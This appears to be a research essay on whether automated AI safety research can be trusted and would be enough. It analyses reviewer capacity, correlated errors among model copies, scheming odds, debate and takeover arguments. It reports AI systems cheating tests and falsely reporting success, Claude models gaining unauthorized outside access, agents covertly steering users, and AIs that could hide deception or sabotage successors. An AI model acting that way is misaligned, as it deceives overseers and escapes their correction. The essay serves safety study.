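At first, people would make most of the important judgments, but agents would make some even in tasks that look well defined. An agent attacking a model to find its weaknesses has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to interpret what it sees and what to report. Later, agents would invent their own measures of alignment and write more of the safety assessments, while people acted more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. A flaw in one of these measures would affect all the research that used it.

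Human scientists make bad judgments too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment and special relativity. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistaken safety assessment, because they could discover the mistake only after a misaligned superintelligence has been deployed.

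Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find than human ones, partly because of training on human approval. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some solutions could rest on concepts that people can't follow, and reviewers with too much research to check may rush.

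Current models sometimes pass off bad work as good when they can't do a task. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results don't show that people would miss the bad work, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

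### Copies as checkers

A developer with a million automated researchers could have them check one another. This would work well if their mistakes were independent, but copies of one model share the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), so the other copies are likely to miss a flaw that one copy misses.

Suppose a single checker misses 20% of serious flaws. Two independent checkers would both miss the same flaw only 4% of the time. Now suppose the checkers are copies of one AI, and 10% of flaws are ones that every copy misses. If each copy independently misses about 11% of the rest, one copy still misses 20% overall, but adding copies soon stops helping because they all miss the same 10%.

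| Checkers | Flaws missed if independent | Flaws missed by copies with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 10% |

One extra checker that also misses 20% of flaws, but has unrelated blind spots, would reduce the 10% to 2%, a larger reduction than any number of further copies could achieve. Such a checker may be hard to find, since different companies train their models on much of the same text, and human reviewers share biases too.

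Shared errors can also spoil a safety assessment when every study in it is sound on its own terms. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers, each providing evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, which all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To put illustrative numbers on it, start with a 40% chance that the agent is scheming, and suppose each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.07%. But if there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is, the chance of scheming is about

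*0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 0.07% ≈ 8%*

or more than 100 times higher. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would leave it at 8%. The only labor that could lower it further is labor spent testing the theory or finding evidence that doesn't depend on it.

### Proposed remedies and a reply

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must become reliable at hard-to-supervise work before anyone depends on them for it, and they see two main ways to achieve this. One is to train agents on related tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might get better at designing honesty tests by learning to predict the results of existing ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns the wrong thing. People also can't confirm that the skill has carried over without some way to judge the harder task or a much better theory of how models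 generalize.

The other is scalable oversight, which would break a hard judgment into easier ones. In a debate between two AIs, for instance, a person might need to judge only the point that decides the dispute. Experts will still disagree on some of these smaller questions, such as how far results from a deliberately misaligned model apply to a real one. Existing methods also have no good way to combine answers that are uncertain and depend on one another, as they do in a safety assessment.

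Some of the proposed experiments could begin now. Researchers could give agents the records of research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, and compare the agents' conclusions with what the projects found. They could also have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and score these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have far less to read, without having to trust an agent to pick out the most important papers.

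The strongest reply is still the one Carlsmith gave in 2025, a year before the paper appeared. It builds on his hope that automated experimenters can improve the methods for judging conceptual work. Many of the problems with judging AI research also affect capabilities research and other profitable uses of AI, so companies have strong reasons to solve them. Until they do, capabilities research may go more slowly too. Anyone who believes that human researchers could solve alignment unaided must also believe that people can recognize a good solution.

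Carlsmith points out weaknesses in this reply. People usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they may not have good reason to believe this about an AI. Mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and science in general may be automated too late in an intelligence explosion to help. Bowkis and colleagues' argument also implies that companies could automate capabilities research, which has clearer feedback, without solving the harder problem.

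The reply is convincing for experiments, where errors mostly reduce the amount of useful work. It is weaker for the safety assessment, because running ten times as many experiments doesn't make the final judgment ten times as reliable.

### What scheming does to the odds

In 2025, Greenblatt estimated the chance of scheming by default at about 20% for an AI that codes better than any person and 40% for a "deferable" AI, one capable enough for developers to hand the work over to. He assumed that developers could survive scheming by the coding AI, but he counted scheming by the deferable AI as immediate failure because the company would have to hand the work over quickly.

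So only the 40% affects his overall odds. The table shows the chance of getting through both of his stages when only the chance of scheming varies. The middle rows use his guesses for well-directed safety work (15%) and for the work he expected companies to do (25%).

| Chance that deferable AI is scheming | Success with ideal choices otherwise | Success with expected choices otherwise |
|---|---|---|
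| None | 64% | 32% |
| 15% | 54% | 27% |
| 25% | 48% | 24% |
| 40%, the default | 38% | 19% |

Given the choices Greenblatt expected, eliminating scheming would raise the chance of success from 24% to 32%. He put the risk that a non-scheming AI is unfit for the handover at 60%, and cutting that to 20% instead would raise the chance of success to 48%. His numbers therefore support the view of Bowkis and colleagues that scheming is far from the whole problem. But this comparison relies on the 60% estimate, which he later withdrew as too pessimistic.

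The 20% figure still lowers the expected amount of labor before deferable AI. Greenblatt expected the final year of that period to produce four effective years of safety research, three of them thanks to AI. If there is a 20% chance that those three are worthless, the expected total for the five calendar years falls from 9.5 effective years to 8.9. The reduction would be larger if people did not discover the scheming in time to discard the work.

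### How much people can check

People already review very little of what AI agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated systems at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) a week as possibly harmful, and that staff read about 50 of them. The systems flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, so the company's agents must produce 50 million to 100 million a week, of which staff read about one in every one to two million. At ten minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts would take more than 400 full-time staff.

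A single investigation can also be too large for people. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one. After Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. At ten minutes per transcript, that review would take a person about 770 working years. An earlier, smaller search run by AI had missed a set of relevant transcripts, which turned out to include a fourth incident.

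These figures measure misbehavior, not whether research results are correct. Checking results is also becoming a constraint. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

The time it takes to check a year's worth of research is important for the estimates of safety labor. If all 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 count did nothing but review AI work for the 17 months of the worked example, they would provide 850 reviewer-years.

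| Time to check one researcher-year of work | Researcher-years checked | Part of the 44 million |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a year | 8,500 | 0.02% |
| A hundredth of a year | 85,000 | 0.2% |
| A thousandth of a year, about two working hours | 850,000 | 2% |

If a developer uses only research that people have checked, the amount it can use is the same whether it runs one million automated researchers or a hundred million. Even the lowest estimate of that amount is almost three times what human safety researchers had produced by 2025.

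The table is too pessimistic for research in which success is easy to recognize. A million AIs could try a million ideas, and people would need to check only the few that worked. Some results, such as formal proofs and scores on a well-designed benchmark, can be checked by computers without human help. The limit applies mainly to conceptual research and to the safety assessment.

Human approval doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favor, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, but the result suggests that reviewers may check less than the hours they spend would indicate.

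### A safety assessment from 2026

Developers already write something like the overall safety assessment that automated alignment would require. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the question of misalignment into eight claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. The company supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of the models themselves. These kinds of evidence differ, but all depend partly on the company's ability to notice misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, though Claude may share blind spots with the models being assessed.

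Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to a blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

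The weakness extends beyond one company. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

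METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic, the models' limited capability, will not hold during an intelligence explosion. Automated researchers are capable by definition, so a developer would need positive evidence that they were aligned, and METR found that part of the case inadequate. Limited capability may already be less reassuring than it was. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much greater access to the company, again judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

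## How much safety research would be enough

Whether millions of researcher-years would be enough depends on how much research the problem needs. The most specific estimate, from Greenblatt, is that it needs 20 serial years of work by more than 100,000 AIs that humans can defer to, finished before AI improves by another three standard deviations.

### A threshold and a ratio

Greenblatt said in the discussion under Raemon's post that he had picked numbers quickly to see how they would work out, and that he should think harder about them if the disagreement depended on them. He didn't derive this figure from a list of unsolved problems or from the history of another science, and he made the threshold somewhat more demanding than he thought necessary. He also assumed a lasting solution at 20 years and an AI takeover at anything less, although he knew that real progress would be gradual.

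The threshold comes to 2 million researcher-years. If Greenblatt's estimate could be off by a factor of 50 in either direction, the true requirement is between 40,000 and 100 million.

The discounts for parallel work apply to the requirement as well as the supply. A workforce of 100,000 is 167 times as large as the human field of 600, so 20 serial years of its work equal 20 × 167^λ effective years of the human field's work. The table compares this with the supply in the 17-month worked example.

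| λ | Greenblatt's threshold | Supply, no waiting | Supply, a tenth of project time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,300 | 73,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.5 | 260 | 1,400 | 290 |
| 0.3 | 93 | 360 | 73 |

The supply exceeds the threshold in five of the six cases, but with the harsher discounts the margin is far smaller than a factor of 50. The comparison also uses the whole window, but AI might gain three standard deviations well before it ends.

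Another weakness of a fixed threshold is that it ignores how hard capabilities research turns out to be. In the worked example, capabilities research uses 836 million researcher-years, so a requirement of 2 million for safety research would mean that safety is about 400 times easier. At the low extreme, where capabilities research needs only about 300,000, the same requirement would mean that safety is nearly seven times harder. Greenblatt's other framing avoids this problem by comparing how much labor safety and capabilities each need for each step up in ability.

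He returned to this ratio in a February 2026 post for Redwood Research on deferring to AIs, where he calls it the "deference-goodness tax". It is the extra effort needed to keep AIs fit to be trusted with the work, divided by the effort spent making them more capable. He thinks it could be negligible, if researchers find methods that keep working as AI improves, or as high as ten, which would mean safety needs 91% of the labor. He expects the tax to vary across capability levels and eventually become small, partly because labor will become plentiful relative to chips, which should favor safety.

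The tax can also be expressed as lead time, the head start a developer needs over its rivals to finish the extra work. Greenblatt guessed that AIs that were well prepared for the handover would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. In one month, a workforce of 20 million does about 1.7 million researcher-years of work, close to his earlier threshold. But at 40 times human speed, it does only 3.3 serial years, far short of the 20 he first assumed. The two guesses are compatible only if the AIs do much of the work while capabilities advance, need less serial work than that, or gain more time. He expects that they could gain time, for example by helping to arrange agreements with rivals.

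His optimism depends on what he calls a "basin of good deference". The first AIs only have to be aligned and wise enough to make their successors more aligned and wiser, so that errors shrink from one generation to the next. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach. He suggests aiming for AIs that match top human experts in safety research and judgment. He guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting AIs to do this safely for even a month, and that going from a month to a decade is easier. If so, the hardest part comes before the handover, when people still have to check the work and usable labor is scarcest.

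### The case that a small share fails

Joe Rogero argues against plans of this kind in *Against Muddling Through*, a series of posts from October 2025, one of which addresses Greenblatt's scenario. Rogero assumes that aiming a superintelligence at human values is at least as hard as building one, and that companies will keep spending most of their resources on capabilities. A company that spends 95% on the easier problem and 5% on the harder one should expect to solve the easier one first, which would leave it with a very capable AI that is not aligned.

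Greenblatt would have to reply that safety research gets much more out of each unit of labor than capabilities research does. Rogero thinks the advantage would have to be at least several orders of magnitude to make up for safety's smaller share and greater difficulty. The smaller share accounts for a factor of 19, so alignment would have to be about 53 times as hard as capabilities for the total to reach 1,000.

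Diminishing returns weaken the objection further. If each extra worker adds less than the last, a team a nineteenth the size works at more than a nineteenth of the pace. On an equally hard problem, it would progress 23% as fast as the larger team at λ = 0.5 and 41% as fast at λ = 0.3. Safety would still fall behind if the two problems were equally hard, but an advantage of 2.4 to 4.4 times would be enough for it to keep up.

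Rogero imagines that when deferable AI arrives, people will have done about 0.1% of the work needed to align a superintelligence. The human field had done about five effective years of work by 2025, and Greenblatt expects another 9.5 before deferable AI. If those 14.5 years are 0.1% of the work, the whole job takes 14,500 effective years. The worked example supplies that much only with no discount for parallel work, and a tenth of it or less at λ = 0.5. Rogero was not trying to estimate labor, but his figure shows that even if nearly all of the work remains, whether there would be enough research can depend on the discounts.

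The two men are also estimating the labor needed for different goals. Rogero counts an AI as aligned if, as a superintelligence, it would steer the world much as people would want after learning more and thinking longer. Greenblatt's initial goal is less demanding and might take far less labor. He wants an AI that reliably pursues its developers' aims when they hand safety research over to it and can't check the results, and that stays open to correction so people can settle the larger questions of value later.

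Rogero doubts the smaller goal is any use. He thinks an AI whose aims conflict even slightly with people's could get more of what it wants by taking power, so partial progress on alignment provides no safety at higher levels of capability, at least until the problem is very nearly solved. He compares training away bad behavior to building stronger lids for a drum while the pressure inside keeps rising. On this view there is no basin, and the ratio of safety labor to capabilities labor is the wrong thing to measure.

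His other objection would apply even if there were enough labor. He predicts that AIs able to do enough thinking to solve alignment could also outwit and defeat humanity, perhaps by hiding changes in the next generation of models. He expects this to hold whether 100,000 AIs work for 20 years each or 10,000 work for 500. He gives this prediction about a 70% chance of being true and says that the whole plan would fail if it is.

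That conclusion also requires that the AIs doing the work be misaligned. Greenblatt agrees that AIs to which people had handed over all safety work could take over if they wanted to, but he thinks prosaic methods and a lot of supervised labor could first make AIs at about the level of top experts trustworthy enough for the handover. He thinks this is much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. He guessed that the chance of scheming was 40% by default and 15% after well-directed safety work. Multiplying these by Rogero's 70% gives a 28% or 10.5% chance that the labor is both dangerous and done by schemers. If misalignment is nearly certain, which is closer to Rogero's view, the chance is about 70%.

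To defend a 5% share, Greenblatt would have to show that the first AIs given the work are honest, that modest improvements in alignment carry over to more capable successors, and that each step needs no more safety labor than that share provides. Rogero would have to show that partial alignment does not carry over, or that each step needs as much safety labor as capabilities labor. Researchers could test some of this by aligning a weak model, training it to be much more capable, and measuring how much more work it takes to restore its earlier behavior. Chen and colleagues' work on a slightly stronger model did not answer that question.

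More labor also won't help if the problem needs a kind of insight the workers lack. Soares doubts that developers can "stack lots of dumb labor into an alignment solution", that finding faults will reveal how to fix them, or that people can tell when research is on the right track. A commenter on Rogero's series compared alignment to an excavation, where adding shovels speeds up the work if the ground is all sand, but there may be rock underneath. Stating the requirement in researcher-years assumes that enough labor will solve the problem.

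### Evidence from below human level

Any estimate made today of how much safety research would be enough relies on experience with AI that people can still mostly supervise. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution and formerly a safety researcher at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks that experience may be a poor guide. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he expects a "phase shift" as AI passes human level. Until then, people can usually judge a model's work and correct its mistakes, but after that models increasingly supply the feedback that trains other models, and none of the existing data comes from that situation.

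Irving's example is the board game Go. A program that trains long enough against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that work only on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. He was once a strong amateur, and noticed the same bad habits in himself after too many games against beginners. A human supervisor is also an opponent of fixed strength, so an AI that keeps training to satisfy the supervisor may go from doing better work to exploiting the supervisor's mistakes. The change might not show until the AI is good enough to find those mistakes.

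Go has an objective winner, so a program can keep getting better at the game by training against stronger and stronger copies of itself. Safety researchers hope for something similar from debates between AIs. Irving described experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people took the place of the AIs and debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several ways to cheat, but she couldn't fix one in which a dishonest debater gave an argument so long and tangled that neither side could find the flaw in it. The honest debater could only insist that there was one. Irving says that nobody has a good solution, and that other forms of scalable oversight probably have the same weakness.

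Tests on present AIs may not show whether this will matter. When these AIs debate, their accuracy collapses after a couple of turns, whereas people can exchange dozens or hundreds of points. A successful test today is therefore weak evidence about debates between AIs that can sustain a complicated argument. If debate fails only once AIs can do that, the earlier research will have solved an easier problem, and much more research could remain than expected.

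Others expect more to carry over. Irving recalls that he and Amodei already disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, when Amodei thought that a model trained on good behavior would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving cites some evidence for Amodei's view from recent work by OpenAI, in which training on good behavior in some areas improved behavior in others. But he also remembers Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions. After the team taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer pointed out that more capable models should generalize better than Sparrow did. Irving accepts that they may, but thinks people rely on this too much.

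Irving thinks the companies' mixture of training good character, having models supervise one another, and closely monitoring them could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. Much depends on how precisely developers have to specify a superintelligence's goals. If training has some tendency to correct its own errors, as in Greenblatt's basin, getting close could be enough. If the goals have to be specified exactly, Irving doesn't think anyone will manage it in time.

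A low error tolerance would be especially hard to meet because researchers may not get many attempts. They learn something from each model before superintelligence, which in a sense gives them more than one attempt. But they may have to understand how superintelligence behaves before they can observe it, which most sciences don't have to do. Researcher-years spent on trial and error help less when the important trials can't be repeated.

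Resolution is therefore investing in theory, which can describe a superintelligent AI before one exists. A researcher might write down a simplified model of such an AI and then try to prove that an oversight method works or fails on it. Irving thinks AI can automate much of this, because a computer can check a proof. Theory could then use a lot of AI labor despite the shortage of human reviewers. But a proof would only show that a method works on the AI in the model, so people would still have to judge how closely the real AI resembles the model.

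A successful method might also run more slowly than the unsafe alternatives, and Irving mentions algorithms that are two to ten times slower. In the 17-month calculation, a twofold slowdown sets a developer back 4.5 months of software progress at the start of the window and about two weeks at the end. A tenfold slowdown sets it back about 11 months at the start and ten weeks at the end. A developer could finish all the necessary research and still not have a large enough lead to apply it, which is one reason Irving wants governments to slow the race.

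### When slow progress means a hard problem

The chance of success depends on how much safety labor is available, how much is needed, and how the two are correlated. Lifland argued that the correlation is probably positive, so a slow takeoff, which supplies more safety labor, tends to come with a harder safety problem.

As a made-up example, suppose a fast takeoff supplies 2 million researcher-years of safety research, a slow one supplies 20 million, and the two are equally likely. Suppose also that making AI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard. If takeoff speed and difficulty are independent, each of the four combinations has a 25% chance. If they are linked, safety is usually easy in a fast takeoff and hard in a slow one.

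| | Safety is easy | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, 2 million supplied | 25% unlinked, 40% linked | 25% unlinked, 10% linked |
| Slow takeoff, 20 million supplied | 25% unlinked, 10% linked | 25% unlinked, 40% linked |

An optimist might think that safety needs 1 million researcher-years if it is easy and 10 million if it is hard. The research then falls short only if takeoff is fast and safety is hard, so the link between fast takeoff and easy safety raises the chance of success from 75% to 90%. A pessimist might think safety needs 4 million researcher-years if it is easy and 40 million if it is hard. Success then requires both a slow takeoff and easy safety, so the link lowers the chance of success from 25% to 10%.

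Greenblatt's counterexample, in which intelligence has a simple core, reverses the link between speed and difficulty. In the last column of the next table, the fast and hard combination and the slow and easy combination each have a 40% chance.

| Requirement if safety is easy or hard | Unlinked | Linked | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million or 10 million | 75% | 90% | 60% |
| 4 million or 40 million | 25% | 10% | 40% |

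Lifland's link would therefore raise Greenblatt's own 80% for the stage after the handover, and it should make someone with Rogero's expectations even more pessimistic. Greenblatt's counterexample moves both estimates back toward even odds.

The link also changes what people should conclude if takeoff turns out to be slow. Learning this raises the pessimist's chance of success from 10% to 20%, rather than from 25% to 50% as it would without the link, because a slow takeoff is evidence that safety is hard. But a slowdown that developers choose gives no reason to think that safety is harder, and if it moves researchers from capabilities to safety, it also raises the share of research that goes to safety.

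### What people can do beforehand

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025) compares two models of how much people's earlier work matters if AI eventually does nearly all the safety research. In the additive model, alignment takes some total amount of research and only the sum of human and AI work counts, so the earlier human work would contribute little. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so the better they understand the subject, the more they get from each AI.

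In the additive model, five more years of research by 600 people would add 3,000 researcher-years, or 0.007%, to the 44 million in the worked example. The safety staff at the start of the window would do the same amount of work in just over a day, and the staff at the end would take about three minutes.

For the multiplicative model, suppose only 20% of the AIs' work is useful, because people often ask the wrong questions or fail to recognize good answers. If the same 3,000 researcher-years of human work raise that to 22%, the useful work grows from 8.8 million to about 9.7 million researcher-years, so each year of human work adds nearly 300 useful years of AI work. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that research experience gained now could be worth ten times as much later, but a factor of ten would still leave the 3,000 researcher-years at less than 0.1% of the total. The early work becomes important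 only if its value grows with the amount of AI labor it guides.

Diminishing returns make such an improvement harder to match by adding AIs. To get 10% more progress this way, a developer needs 21% more AIs at λ = 0.5 and 37% more at λ = 0.3.

Nobody has measured the multiplier over a whole field. In experiments with Claude agents, human direction helped Wen and colleagues' agents but made no difference to Chen and colleagues'. The multiplier may be close to one where the AI already has a score to aim for. It should be larger for conceptual work, where somebody has to decide what counts as progress. One commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post could get useful answers from language models only when he almost knew the answer already, because otherwise he couldn't tell good answers from convincing wrong ones. He thought the multiplier could be negative for people who understood too little.

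Another commenter agreed that preparation matters but disagreed about what to prepare. He didn't expect a shortage of expert supervisors to last long, and thought the lasting obstacle would be that developers couldn't safely use their most powerful AIs. He argued that people should therefore work on oversight now, which would help with every research problem. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that nobody can scientifically estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so without more basic research, nobody can say how much a given method of oversight reduces it. The commenter proposed a compromise that would also prioritize two other kinds of problems: those that AI will be slow to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual questions, and those that a few years of human effort could turn into problems AI can work on quickly.

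Steven Byrnes made a broader case for early work in *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023). Endgame safety is his term for the safety work left until people are already working with powerful and possibly uncontrollable AI. He agrees that some of it has to wait, such as checking each line of the final program for dangerous bugs. But he rejects the argument that researchers should therefore hurry toward the endgame. Bringing it forward by five years, he argues, is like putting every safety researcher to sleep for five years, because they would face the same endgame without the work they could have done in that time.

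He also rejects the argument for moving resources from present research to the endgame, when researchers will know more about the AI they are dealing with. He replies that they will also be short of time, and that many tasks, such as conceptual research and building complex tools, take years however many people work on them. Fast AIs that a developer can copy weaken part of this argument, but they help less with persuasion, another of his examples. Geologists took decades to accept plate tectonics, and some sceptics never did. Company leaders and officials will still think at human speed when AIs bring them an unwelcome finding.

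Early results can also influence developers' choice of AI design. Late in the race, researchers might discover that a design is fundamentally unsafe and that the only remedy is to start again with another. In the worked example, a developer that did so at the end of the window would need a lead of up to 17 months to regain the same capabilities. Had researchers made the discovery years earlier, switching might have set the developer back very little. Byrnes adds that researchers can see a failure clearly without knowing how to fix it. If they catch a model deceiving them, they might train away the signs and produce a model that is better at hiding its deception.

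A more careful argument for an early endgame, which Byrnes associates with Kaj Sotala and Rohin Shah, is that if powerful AI arrives sooner, there will be fewer spare chips for it to use, so takeoff may be slower and leave more time for safety. Byrnes answers that this requires guessing which shortages will hold back capabilities and safety, and in what order. In 2023, he already thought there was more than enough computing power for a fast takeoff once somebody knew how to build the AI.

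A commenter on his essay gave a different reason, based on the safety share. Suppose three companies have the best models and one of them puts all its automated researchers on safety, so that a third of the total labor goes there. Two years later, five less careful companies have caught up, and the share has fallen to an eighth. By the s/(1 − s) formula, safety labor falls from a half to a seventh of capabilities labor, a drop by a factor of 3.5. Two more years of human research could never make up for that in the additive model, and could do so in the multiplicative model only by making the AIs' work 3.5 times as useful. But the example depends on one company putting all its automated researchers on safety, and Anthropic's own estimate of safety's share for July 2026 was 6% of its research computing power. If every company gives safety about the same small share, the overall share doesn't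 fall as more companies catch up.
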